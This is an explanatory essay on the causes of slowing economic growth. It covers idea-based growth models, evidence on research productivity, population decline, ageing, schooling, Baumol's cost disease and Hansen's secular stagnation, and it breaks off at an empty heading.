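Paul Romer built a growth model in 1990 on the fact that any number of people can use an idea at the same time. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet. A million office workers need a million computers, but programmers have to write the program only once. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person.

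In a simplified version of Romer's model, the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to the number of researchers, L:

growth of A = c × L

Here c is a constant. If a thousand researchers raise A by 2% this year, the same thousand will raise it by 2% every year, so A grows exponentially even if the number of researchers stays fixed. Economists call this endogenous growth, because the growth rate depends on choices inside the model, such as how many people do research.

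The equation also implies that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, objected in 1995 that the United States had about five times as many scientists and engineers in research in the late 1980s as in 1950, but its growth rate had not risen.

Jones's alternative adds two parameters:

growth of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The first, λ, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling their number raises growth by 68%. The second, β, measures how quickly percentage improvements get harder as technology advances. If β is 1, the same number of researchers produces half the growth rate once A has doubled. If β is 0 and λ is 1, the equation reduces to Romer's.

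Growth can now stay constant only if L^λ × A^(−β) stays constant. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the first factor grows at λn. If technology grows at rate g, the second factor shrinks at βg. The two cancel out when λn = βg, so long-run growth is:

g = λn / β

With λ = 1 and β = 3, for example, the number of researchers must grow by 3% a year for technology to grow by 1%. In this kind of growth, called semi-endogenous, research still produces all the growth, but moving more people into research cannot permanently raise the growth rate. If a country permanently doubles its research force, growth jumps and then falls back, leaving technology about 26% higher than it would otherwise have been.

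How fast growth falls back after a boost depends on β. In Jones's calculations, a boost raises growth from 1% to 2%. Half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years if β = 3, but only after about two centuries if β = 0.2.

The share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%, so in the very long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Ideas cross borders, so a country's growth does not depend on its own population. Luxembourg, for example, benefits from research all over the world.

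If the number of researchers stays constant, the equation produces the damped growth that Groth and colleagues described, with β as the damping coefficient. Technology then grows linearly if β = 1 and grows without limit even if β = 3.

### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether β is above zero by comparing growth rates with research effort:

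research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers equals research spending divided by the wage of a scientist or similarly skilled worker. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review of the debate, explains the reason for dividing by the wage. If an industry spends $20 million on research in a year when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million in a year when they earn $80,000, it could hire a thousand scientists in either year, so its research effort has not changed.

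Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, which is growth of about 35% a year. By 2014, it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep up this pace as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen by about 7% a year.

| | Growth rate | Increase in research effort | β, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
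| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | steady at about 35% a year | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Yields of four US crops, 1969–2009 | steady at about 1.5% a year | 6- to 24-fold | 6–7 for corn and soybeans |
| US total factor productivity since the 1930s | steady or falling | about 20-fold | 3 |

The last column follows from the equation. With λ = 1, research productivity equals c × A^(−β), so it falls by about β% whenever technology improves by 1%. For chips, research productivity fell by 7% a year while A grew by 35%, so β is 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while total factor productivity (TFP) grew by less than 2%, so β is about 3.

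By this measure, new ideas get harder to find more slowly in chipmaking than in the economy as a whole. Each doubling of chip density raised the research needed for the next doubling by only about 15%, while a doubling of TFP multiplies by eight the research needed to sustain the same growth rate.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by years of life saved, and research effort by the number of scientific articles or clinical trials. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. Starting in 1985 makes the decline look larger, though, because research productivity for cancer had risen over the previous decade.

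The estimate of 3 for the whole economy is rough. If λ is 0.75 instead of 1, the same data give a β of about 2. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes two studies that pooled many earlier estimates. One found that extra research effort has strongly diminishing returns, which suggests a λ well below 1. The other found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of existing ideas, which would put β much closer to 0 than to 3. The pooled estimates often rely on patents rather than TFP, so they may measure something different.

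### Is a constant percentage the right standard?

Many critics accept that research effort has grown faster than productivity, but deny that this shows ideas are getting harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the chip example, points out that 25 doublings had made chips about 32 million times as dense. The latest doubling therefore added far more transistors than the first, and the commentary questions why it should take the same number of researchers.

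Clancy illustrates the disagreement with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, total agricultural research was roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Because yields had climbed from about 100 to 150 bushels per acre, the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas had become harder to find, since the same effort produced a smaller percentage gain, while someone who measured the gain in bushels would say that nothing had changed.

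In the equation, the person counting bushels is describing the case where β = 1 and the number of researchers is constant. If the whole economy worked this way, that would fully explain the linear growth in TFP that Philippon found.

But the number of researchers grew. From 1933 to 2019, research effort rose about twentyfold, while American TFP on Philippon's straight line rose by a factor of between three and four. With λ = 1, β has to be a little over 3 for the yearly increments to stay the same. Equal increments therefore required more and more research, and they would have shrunk if research effort had stopped growing.

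Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel raised a different objection in 2021. They argued that the studies track the wrong things, because progress consists mostly of new kinds of technology. Improving horses may get harder, but that matters little once someone has invented the car. They also rejected TFP as a measure of innovation. This second objection is reasonable, since TFP fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, and neither country can have lost that much technology.

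Bloom and colleagues partly anticipated the first objection. Their health data cover successive kinds of treatment, from chemotherapy to gene therapy, and saving a year of life still took more and more research. They also looked at American firms, which can switch to new technologies whenever that is more profitable. A given percentage increase in a firm's sales, employment or stock-market value also took more research over time, and Clancy reports that a later study found the same in China and Germany. But firms also grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to research, and none of these measures counts ideas directly.

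Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide this year's growth by this year's researchers, although agricultural research affects yields over many years. This delay can distort the measured trend in research productivity if research effort grew at different speeds in different periods. If effort always grows by 4% a year, the effort of twenty years earlier is always about 46% of current effort, so the delay does not create a false decline.

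Alston and Pardey also stress that knowledge loses value. When pests adapt to a resistant crop, breeders have to find a new variety just to keep yields from falling. As yields rise, more research may go into maintaining past gains, which lowers growth per researcher even if new ideas are as easy to find as before.

### More patents but less growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patents to measure ideas rather than inferring them from productivity. They linked American firms' research spending to their patents and found that the average number of patents per unit of research had risen over the past four decades. Firms with faster growth in patents also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship was fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents do not account for, however, declined.

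Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on a 2025 version of the study, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by about 50% since 1977, although the data are too noisy to rule out no increase. "Breakthrough" patents per research dollar had tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

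Patents are also an imperfect measure. The United States strengthened patent rights in the 1980s, which encouraged firms to patent inventions they might previously have kept secret. The breakthrough measure partly corrects for this, but it favours fields such as software, where many later patents use similar language.

The effect of patents on productivity can also change. If a thousand patents once raised productivity by 1% and now raise it by 0.5%, ideas are as easy to find as before but growth is harder to achieve. The steady relationship between patents and productivity within firms is evidence against such a decline. However, the stock market value of the average new patent has fallen. Asterisk attributes this to markets in which the most innovative firms no longer gain customers from weaker rivals. This problem with competition would not reduce the supply of ideas.

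Direct measures of science are less encouraging than patent data. Clancy reports that until the 1970s, almost 90% of science Nobel Prizes went to discoveries less than twenty years old, compared with about half today. Recent papers also receive a smaller share of citations than they did in the 1960s. An ageing scientific workforce or the way universities reward researchers could explain these trends, so they do not prove that there are fewer discoveries left to make.

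### How much past growth was temporary?

If growth depends on the number of researchers, a country can grow quickly for a long time by moving more people into research. American GDP per person has risen by about 2% a year since 1950, and Jones estimates how much of that growth came from this and other temporary changes.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
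| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| More people | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The third row mainly reflects the decline of discrimination against women and Black Americans, which let more people enter the occupations they were best at. Jones calls this figure uncertain, partly because another study found that American manufacturing had become worse at directing resources to productive firms.

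The first four sources all have limits. People cannot spend their whole lives at school, and no more than 100% of them can work or do research. Each change raises the level of income, but growth from it ends once the change is complete. Only population growth can continue indefinitely in this model, and it accounts for less than a fifth of past growth. When the other sources run out, income per person would grow by about 0.3% a year.

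That figure is based on the assumptions that the workforce grows by 1% a year and that a 1% increase in researchers eventually raises income per person by a third of 1%. Jones chose the second number partly because it fits earlier work. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), which he wrote with John Fernald, divides idea growth of 1.61% a year by growth in research of 4.2%, which gives 0.38.

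The true effect could be larger than a third, because official statistics miss much of what people do to find new ideas, such as starting a new kind of business. If this uncounted research grew more slowly than counted research, each extra researcher must have contributed more than the official figures imply. The long-run forecast depends on the accuracy of this estimate. If the effect were one half instead of a third, population growth of 1% would sustain income growth of 0.5%.

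The decline would also take time. Suppose growth from new ideas is 1% a year today, the research share stops rising immediately, and the workforce grows by 1% a year. With β = 3, Jones's formula implies that growth from ideas would take almost thirty years to fall from 1% to 0.67%, halfway to its new long-run rate.

*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) uses the same accounting to warn that growth could slow once the temporary forces fade. But the world's research force may still have a lot of room to grow. China and India have only recently begun to give large numbers of talented people the chance to do research, and women are still a minority of inventors. With β = 3, quadrupling the number of researchers would eventually raise the level of technology by almost 60%. This source of growth would also be temporary, but it could last for decades, and machines that do research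 could add to it.

### Were the great inventions a one-off?

Robert Gordon, an American economic historian, is pessimistic for a different reason. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he attributes the fast growth of the mid-twentieth century to a few inventions from about 1870 to 1900, including electric power, the internal combustion engine, and running water with indoor plumbing. Their effects took decades to spread. By his estimates, American TFP grew by less than 0.5% a year between 1890 and 1920, 1.9% between 1920 and 1970, and 0.4% between 2004 and 2014.

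Gordon argues that many of these gains could happen only once. Travel speeds rose from that of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958, and have not risen since, except for the few passengers who flew on Concorde. In 1885, a typical housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tonnes of water. Running water ended that work, a gain that cannot be repeated. Computers and the internet have changed entertainment and communication a great deal, but he thinks they have done much less for the rest of life. They raised TFP growth to about 1% a year, but only from 1994 to 2004.

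He expected smaller gains in schooling, an ageing population, inequality and public debt to slow growth further. He forecast that American GDP per person would grow by 0.8% a year from 2015 to 2040, but it grew by about 1.7% a year over the first ten years.

Gordon seems right that each of these gains had a natural end. But the gains from coal, railways and cotton also ended, and total output kept growing because other industries replaced them. His argument therefore also depends on future inventions being less important, which the history of past ones cannot establish. His own figures also show that productivity can grow slowly for decades after a great invention, so an economist using them in 1920 could have concluded that electricity was a disappointment.

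Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Gordon's colleague at Northwestern University, expects technology to keep advancing because it gives scientists better tools. Even if the easiest discoveries have already been made, he argues, better tools bring harder ones within reach. The microscope made it possible to discover bacteria, and X-ray crystallography revealed the structure of DNA. Today's researchers have powerful computers, lasers and cheap gene sequencing.

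Other optimists emphasise that inventors combine existing ideas. A hundred ideas make 4,950 possible pairs, and two hundred make 19,900, so the possibilities grow much faster than the number of ideas. But most combinations are useless, and finding the useful ones requires testing. Martin Weitzman, who modelled this process in 1998, concluded that people's capacity to develop ideas would limit growth, since the number of possible ideas is practically unlimited.

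The semi-endogenous equation can accommodate both Gordon's and Mokyr's arguments, because β is the net result of better tools, which lower it, and the exhaustion of easy discoveries, which raises it. An estimate of 3 suggests that exhaustion has had the stronger effect in the economy as a whole. Drug research is a good test because its tools improved enormously, yet the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010.

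Mokyr could answer that productivity statistics miss many of the benefits. The economist Noah Smith likewise argues in Noahpinion's *Answering the techno-pessimists, part 3* that TFP and technological progress are different things. A solar panel that replaces a coal plant, for example, may add little to measured output even if it greatly reduces pollution. This is a good reason not to infer the state of science from TFP, but it does not show that income will grow faster.

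### When the number of researchers shrinks

None of the arguments so far implies a ceiling on income. A constant number of researchers would keep finding ideas, but more slowly. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) shows that income can level off if the number of researchers shrinks.

Suppose that a fixed share of people do research and the population falls at a constant rate η. The number of researchers after t years is then L₀ × e^(−ηt), and the equation becomes:

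growth of A = c × L₀^λ × e^(−ληt) × A^(−β)

Multiplying both sides by β × A^β gives the yearly change in A^β on the left. On the right is a quantity that shrinks at a constant rate, so the sum of all future changes is finite. Adding them up, with g₀ as the initial growth rate, gives:

A = A₀ × [1 + (β × g₀ / (λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

As time passes, e^(−ληt) goes to zero and technology approaches a ceiling:

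A\* = A₀ × [1 + β × g₀ / (λη)]^(1/β)

With initial growth of 1% a year, β = 3, λ = 1 and a population that falls by 0.5% a year, the term in brackets is 1 + 0.03 / 0.005 = 7. Its cube root is about 1.9, so technology never reaches twice its present level. The table compares this case with cases that have the same initial growth rate but a constant or growing population.

| Technology level (today = 1) | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 400 years | Ceiling |
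|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls 0.5% a year | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.84 | 1.91 |
| Population stays constant | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.91 | 2.35 | none |
| Population grows 0.5% a year | 1.39 | 1.70 | 2.25 | 3.40 | none |

After 50 years the three levels are within about 5% of each other, so it would be hard to tell from productivity data alone which path the economy was on. Most of the slowdown in the first decades comes from β, and population becomes decisive only later.

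Romer's original model also has a ceiling if the population shrinks, but it is higher, at e^(g₀/η) times the present level, or about 7.4 times in this example. In these models, a shrinking population therefore produces a ceiling whether or not ideas are getting harder to find, but the ceiling is lower if they are.

Women in rich countries have, on average, fewer than the roughly two children needed to keep the population stable without immigration. In the United Nations figures that Jones used, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy, and all three have fallen since. World population is still growing, however. The United Nations' 2024 projections put its peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, so a worldwide decline would come mostly after 2100.

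### Ways around the ceiling

A shrinking population might raise income without new ideas by leaving each person with more machines. But capital per person keeps rising only if the population shrinks faster than capital wears out, and Jones puts the rate of population decline at 1% or less and the rate of depreciation at no less than 3 to 5%. Land does not wear out in the same way, but having more of it per person would not raise income without limit.

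A larger share of people could do research as the population shrinks. If the population falls by 0.5% a year, each doubling of that share would offset about 139 years of decline. Research employs only a small part of the world's workforce, so the share could double several times, and the ceiling could be centuries away. Migration to cities could have a similar effect if people there have more new ideas.

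Better education might also sustain growth, though this is more contested. Parents with fewer children can spend more on the schooling of each, and in a model that Holger Strulik, Klaus Prettner and Alexia Prskawetz published in 2013, this can keep knowledge growing after the population begins to shrink. Jones doubts that it can do so forever, because researchers' skills would have to grow exponentially. People whose parents had twice as much human capital would then have to learn twice as much in every hour of school, and he sees essentially no evidence that they do.

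Birth rates might also recover. Groups that have many children, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, make up a growing share of their countries' populations, and if their children also have large families, the average could rise. Governments could also encourage births, but Jones finds that waiting is risky. After a long enough decline, so much knowledge exists relative to the number of people that an extra researcher adds very little. Even a government that cared about future generations might then no longer find it worthwhile to make the population grow.

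All of this assumes that more people make an economy more productive. A simple comparison of countries cannot test that, because ideas spread between countries and rich countries attract migrants. Michael Peters found a better test in *Market Size and Spatial Growth* (2022). After the Second World War, about eight million ethnic Germans expelled from Eastern Europe settled in West Germany and increased its population by almost 20%. Counties that took in more of them went on to have higher income per person. His model implies that the newcomers had raised average national income by about 12% after 25 years.

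Jones assumes that income eventually rises by about a third of the percentage increase in population, so 20% more people would raise it by about 6%. Peters's estimate is larger, but part of it comes from the industrialisation of rural areas, which can happen only once. It also concerns a sudden increase in population within one country, where businesses gained customers and workers at the same time. It is still unclear whether a slow worldwide decline in population would lower income in the same way.

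## What have ageing, schooling and the move to services done to growth?

Population affects income through the supply of ideas, but also more directly: when a smaller share of a country's inhabitants work, the country produces less per inhabitant, even if each worker is as productive as before. In *Fully Grown* (2019), Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, argues that this is the main reason growth slowed in the United States. He also thinks most of the slowdown is a by-product of earlier prosperity.

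### Vollrath's accounts

American GDP per capita grew by 2.25% a year from 1950 to 2000, but by only 1.00% a year from 2000 to 2016. Vollrath uses growth accounting to explain this 1.25-percentage-point drop. The first four rows of the table make up human capital, which he defines broadly to include the number of workers and their hours.

| Contribution to growth, percentage points a year | 1950–2000 | 2000–2016 | Change |
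|---|---|---|---|
| Workers per inhabitant | 0.45 | −0.35 | −0.80 |
| Education | 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.39 |
| Experience | 0.05 | 0.08 | +0.03 |
| Weekly hours | −0.25 | −0.19 | +0.06 |
| Physical capital | −0.22 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Productivity | 1.51 | 1.26 | −0.25 |
| GDP per capita | 2.25 | 1.00 | −1.25 |

In this calculation, physical capital adds to growth only if it grows faster than output. It grew slightly more slowly, so its contribution is slightly negative. Human capital's contribution includes the effect of the extra machines and buildings that firms install when they have more workers. With the usual formula, human capital's direct effect would be about a third smaller.

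Vollrath then assigns the decline to causes:

| Cause | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Smaller families and ageing | 0.80 |
| Shift from goods to services | 0.20 |
| Less movement of workers between jobs, and fewer firms opening and closing | 0.15 |
| Fewer people moving to other regions | 0.10 |
| Taxes, regulation, trade and inequality | 0 |

He gets the services figure by calculating how much overall productivity growth falls when industries with slow productivity growth take a larger share of the economy. The next two figures rest on evidence that productivity rises when better firms replace worse ones and when workers move to more productive jobs or cities. Both have happened less in the United States since 2000.

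These shares are less precise than they look, because they do not follow directly from the accounts. The 0.80 points match the fall in workers per inhabitant, although Clancy, in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, attributes them to human capital as a whole. The slowdown in education has no separate row. The next three causes all work through productivity and add up to 0.45 points, but measured productivity growth fell by only 0.25 points.

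A simpler calculation gives a similar result. Edward Glaeser, a Harvard economist, reports in the Manhattan Institute's *‘Fully Grown’ Review* that GDP per worker grew by 1.38% a year from 1970 to 2000 and by 1.29% from 2000 to 2019. On that measure, growth hardly slowed.

Both calculations depend on the choice of 2000 as the dividing year. American productivity kept growing quickly until the mid-2000s, so a period that starts in 2000 averages the end of a boom with the slump that followed. Vollrath's earlier period includes the slow decades after 1973. The number of workers explains much of the slowdown in income per person after 2000, but it cannot explain why output per hour slowed a few years later.

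### How ageing lowers income per person

Suppose output per worker rises by 1.5% a year while the share of people who work falls from 50% to 45% over twenty years. The falling share reduces growth by about half a percentage point a year, so income per person grows by only about 1%. Once the share settles at 45%, growth returns to 1.5%. Income per person remains 10% lower than if the share had stayed at 50%, but it does not level off.

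For a few decades after birth rates fall, the share of people who work rises, because there are fewer children and no more pensioners than before. It falls when the large older generations retire. The United States went through both stages. Vollrath estimates that the baby boomers' arrival in the workforce, together with their better education, had raised annual growth by about 1.25 percentage points by 1990, compared with the years just after the war. That boost has since disappeared. Growth of 2.25% was therefore partly due to a temporary demographic boost, and is a poor standard for normal growth.

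Japan shows how much ageing can distort comparisons between countries. Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2023), in *The Wealth of Working Nations*, divided GDP by the number of people aged 15 to 64 instead of the whole population:

| 1991–2019, % growth a year | Population aged 15–64 | GDP per capita | GDP per person aged 15–64 | GDP per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.53 |
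| United Kingdom | 0.46 | 1.53 | 1.62 | 1.37 |
| Germany | −0.09 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.31 |
| France | 0.27 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| Japan | −0.54 | 0.76 | 1.39 | 1.26 |
| Italy | −0.08 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Japan's GDP per capita grew less than half as fast as America's, but about 70% of the gap disappears when GDP is divided by the working-age population instead. From 1998 to 2019, output per working-age adult rose by 31.9% in Japan and 29.5% in America. Of the countries compared, only Italy remains far behind on this measure.

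The economist Scott Sumner correctly objects in *Japan is not doing well* that many Japanese work past 65. Their output counts in GDP, but they are left out of the working-age population that GDP is divided by, which makes Japan look better. Accounting for them changes little. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues repeated the calculation for ages 15 to 69, the growth gap with the United States widened from 0.26 to 0.37 percentage points a year. Output per hour, which includes the hours of older workers, gives a gap of 0.27.

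Ageing explains why Japan grew more slowly than the United States much better than it explains why American growth slowed. In the United States, output per inhabitant and output per working-age adult grew at almost the same rate. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also built a model in which technology improves at a constant rate and only the population changes. It tracks most countries well but misses a lasting drop in output after the financial crisis in the United States, Britain and Spain.

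Their data also raise a problem for Vollrath. The share of Americans aged 15 to 64 was almost the same in 2019 as in 1991, while the number of workers per inhabitant fell by more than 5% between 2000 and 2016. Most of that fall probably took place among people under 65. Ageing within this group may still have contributed, because people in their early sixties work less than people in their forties, but a decline in employment unrelated to age also contributed.

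Low birth rates may not slow growth at all, according to recent research. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* reports that countries with lower birth rates had higher income per worker and no less total output, despite having fewer people of working age. One fewer birth per 100 inhabitants each year was associated with about 16% more growth in total factor productivity (TFP) over thirty years. The suggested reason is that firms short of workers invest in automation and other labour-saving technology. Some of the countries with the steepest falls in births, such as South Korea and China, were also catching up quickly for other reasons, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. But American regions with lower birth rates also shifted towards high-tech industries, which catching up cannot explain.

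### Why the gains from schooling run out

Education contributed 0.70 percentage points a year to American growth before 2000 and 0.31 points afterwards. The average worker's education rises when the young people entering the workforce have spent longer at school than the people retiring. It can therefore keep rising for decades after each new group of young workers has stopped getting more schooling than the group before it.

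Suppose people work for forty years, each year's new workers have a tenth of a year more schooling than the last, and each extra year of school makes a worker 10% more productive. Average schooling then rises by a tenth of a year annually and adds about 1 percentage point to growth. If new workers' schooling now stops increasing, the average still rises as less-schooled workers retire, but by less each year. After twenty years the contribution to growth has halved, and after forty it is zero, because everyone in the workforce has the same schooling.

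Schooling per person cannot rise forever, because each extra year at school delays the start of work. If it stopped rising in the United States, annual growth would eventually fall by up to another 0.3 percentage points from its 2000–2016 rate.

The World Bank's *The fading dividend of past human capital reforms* estimates that better education and health currently raise the average worker's productivity worldwide by almost 1% a year. If children's schooling and health stopped improving, this rate would fall by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points per decade and approach zero around 2080, when today's children retire. Further reforms could slow or even halt the decline, but the World Bank's economists stress that pupils would have to learn more at school. The projection leaves out universities. Including them would add 0.1 to 0.2 points without changing the downward trend.

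### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol explained why growth might slow as an economy moves from goods to services. In many services, a worker's time and attention are part of what the customer is paying for, so it is hard to produce more with the same labour. A factory that makes the same number of equally good laptops with half as many workers has doubled its productivity, but a restaurant that halves its staff gives its customers worse service.

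Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in one sector and by 0.5% in another. Growth in the whole economy is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of spending:

total growth = fast sector's share × 3% + slow sector's share × 0.5%

If each sector receives half of all spending, total growth is 1.75%. If the slow sector's share rises to 75%, total growth falls to about 1.1%, even though neither sector has slowed.

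The slow sector's share can rise because of its own low productivity growth. Employers in both sectors have to pay similar wages to attract workers. As wages rise, a haircut gets more expensive compared with a laptop, because the hairdresser still needs about as much time for it. In this example, the slow sector's relative price rises by about 2.5% a year. If people keep buying the two products in the same proportions, they spend a growing share of their income on the slow sector's product. The table shows this process with a constant number of workers. The last column shows what happens if the slow sector's productivity does not grow.

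| Years from now | Slow sector's share of spending | Total growth | Income | Income if the slow sector's productivity is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.75% | 100 | 100 |
| 45 | 75% | 1.12% | 188 | 158 |
| 90 | 90% | 0.75% | 282 | 187 |
| 135 | 97% | 0.59% | 378 | 196 |

In the main case, growth falls towards 0.5%, the slow sector's own rate, and income rises without limit. Income has a ceiling only in the last column. Half of the workers start in the slow sector, so moving the rest there can at most double its output. Since people want the two products in fixed proportions, total income can never exceed 200.

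Both cases depend on how people respond to prices. The slow sector's share would rise more slowly, or even fall, if people replaced expensive services with cheaper ones, and it would rise faster if they wanted more services as they grew richer.

### How large is the effect?

In *Baumol's Diseases*, William Nordhaus tested these ideas on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Prices did rise faster in industries where productivity grew slowly. Output in those industries fell relative to the rest, but their share of the economy still increased, which lowered overall productivity growth.

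Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, used data on 63 industries from 1949 to 2019 to calculate how fast productivity would have grown if every industry's share of the economy had stayed as it was around 1950. TFP would have grown by 0.81% a year instead of 0.57%, and would have been 18% higher by 2019. Labour productivity, adjusted for workers' skills, would have grown by 1.67% a year instead of 1.51%. Nordhaus's estimates of the lost growth were larger, between 0.27 and 0.89 percentage points a year depending on the method, partly because he did not adjust for skills and his data ended before the effect weakened.

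The shift to services reduced TFP growth most in the 1980s, by 0.48 points a year, and by only 0.13 points in the 2010s. This makes it a doubtful explanation for a slowdown that began after 2000. For labour productivity, the loss averaged about 0.14 points a year before 1999 and 0.20 afterwards. This increase of 0.06 points is much smaller than the 0.20 points in Vollrath's list. For TFP, the loss was smaller after 1999. Services continued to expand, so the effect on TFP must have weakened because the productivity gap between growing and shrinking industries narrowed.

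Productivity growth also differs greatly among services. Duernecker and colleagues divide them into a progressive group, which includes telecommunications, air transport and wholesale trade, and a stagnant group, which includes hospitals, schools, law firms and restaurants. Since 1947, productivity has grown by 2.35% a year in the progressive group, faster than in goods, and by 0.33% in the stagnant group. The stagnant group's figure may be low partly because statisticians missed improvements in quality.

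Their projections to 2089 suggest that growth will slow only a little further. Goods production has already shrunk from 45% to 20% of the economy, so few workers are left to move from it into services. The balance between the two kinds of services also hardly changes in the projections. If each sector keeps its productivity growth of 1999–2019, overall labour productivity grows by 0.81% a year in 2019–2039 and by 0.74% in 2069–2089. Even if productivity in stagnant services stopped growing, the rate in 2069–2089 would be 0.65%.

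Over longer periods, growth depends heavily on whether people switch from stagnant to progressive services as the stagnant ones become more expensive. Duernecker and colleagues find that they do. In their model, services with near-zero productivity growth can then never take over the economy, because they would become too expensive. But spending shares respond only very weakly to prices. When the relative price of stagnant services rises by 1%, the quantity people buy falls by about 1.03% relative to progressive services. If it fell by exactly 1%, spending shares would not change, and a model with that value fits the data almost as well. The projection for this century is therefore better supported than the claim that growth can never fall to zero.

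Other research puts more weight on slowdowns within industries than on shifts between them. Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends*, estimate that sector-specific developments account for about three quarters of long-run changes in American GDP growth. In *How Have Changing Sectoral Trends Affected GDP Growth?* (2019), they trace 60% of the decline in growth since 1950 to slower growth in three sectors: construction, nondurable goods, and professional and business services. These sectors have a large effect because they supply many others. The figures are for total GDP, so they also include slower growth in the number of workers.

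### Is slow growth a sign of success?

Vollrath calls the slowdown a success because he thinks people would not want to undo its causes. Families became smaller as wages rose, women gained access to universities and professions, and contraception improved. Spending moved to services because goods had become so cheap. Destroying half of all cars, furniture and computers would bring back faster productivity growth for a while, since people would spend heavily to replace them, but nobody would be better off.

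He is less sure about the decline in moves between jobs and regions, which he lists as a possible failure. High rents may keep people out of the most productive cities. Clancy, drawing on work by Patrick Coate and Kyle Mangum, offers a more benign explanation, which is that more people now live near family and friends and so have less reason to leave. In 1960, 20% of the American-born residents of Los Angeles came from California, compared with 71% in 2010. Coate and Mangum attribute about two thirds of the decline in mobility to such local ties.

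The employment part of the argument is weaker. Edwards (2020) points out in *Is this the secret of successful slowing?* that the share of Americans aged 15 to 64 who had a job or were looking for one fell by more than four percentage points after 2000. Without that fall, the workforce would have been 5% larger by 2020. Spread over twenty years, this is about 0.25 percentage points of growth a year, or almost a third of what Vollrath attributes to smaller families and ageing. Some of the people missing from the workforce were studying for longer or had chosen to retire early, but others had lost factory jobs and not found new ones. The starting year also matters, because a long boom had pushed employment unusually high by 2000.

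Glaeser accepts most of Vollrath's account but doubts that productivity in services must grow slowly. A string quartet will always need four players, but he thinks few industries are like that. He thinks productivity could rise much faster in health care, hotels and construction, and he blames much of the slow growth on regulation, such as land-use rules that prevent builders from working on a large scale. Vollrath replies that more heavily regulated states and industries have not grown more slowly than others, though that comparison would miss the effect of rules that hold back the whole country.

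Australia is a useful comparison because it is also a rich service economy. Edwards reports that its employment rate had reached a record high before the pandemic and that its workers' skills were still improving, yet its growth in income per person had slowed too. He attributes the slowdown to weaker investment and productivity, and sees no sign that the expansion of services was responsible.

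## Are weak demand, crises or less competition holding growth down?

Governments can do little about ageing or the end of catch-up growth, but they can do more about a shortage of spending or competition. If either shortage is causing the slowdown, faster growth could return.

### Hansen's argument

The best-known theory of lasting weak demand dates from the Great Depression. In *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth*, the Harvard economist Alvin Hansen (1939) argued that the United States was suffering from secular (long-lasting) stagnation, or "sick recoveries which die in their infancy". Households save part of their income, so everyone can have a job only if businesses invest as much as households would save at full employment. If businesses invest less, total spending falls short and they lay people off. Income then falls until households save no more than businesses want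 to invest.

Suppose an economy needs $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly output, and output grows by 3% a year, half of it because the population is growing. Firms then have to add capital worth 9% of output each year. If the population stops growing and output per person keeps rising at the same pace, they need to add only 4.5%. If households still want to save 9%, their planned saving exceeds the investment firms need by 4.5% of output.

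Hansen estimated that population growth had accounted for about 60% of American investment in the late nineteenth century and 40% of Western Europe's. Settling new land had also absorbed a lot of investment. With both outlets closing, only new technology remained, and he did not expect it to arrive at a steady pace. When an industry like the railways stops growing, its investment drops even if its output stays high, because it no longer needs extra capacity. Hansen doubted that lower interest rates would help much. He favoured public spending but feared that too much would push up costs.

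His theory is mainly about unemployment. The economic historian Kevin O'Rourke distinguishes secular stagnation, in which demand stays too weak unless the government acts, from the fear that the growth trend is falling. An economy could remain 5% below its capacity while that capacity grew as fast as before.

### Why the forecast failed

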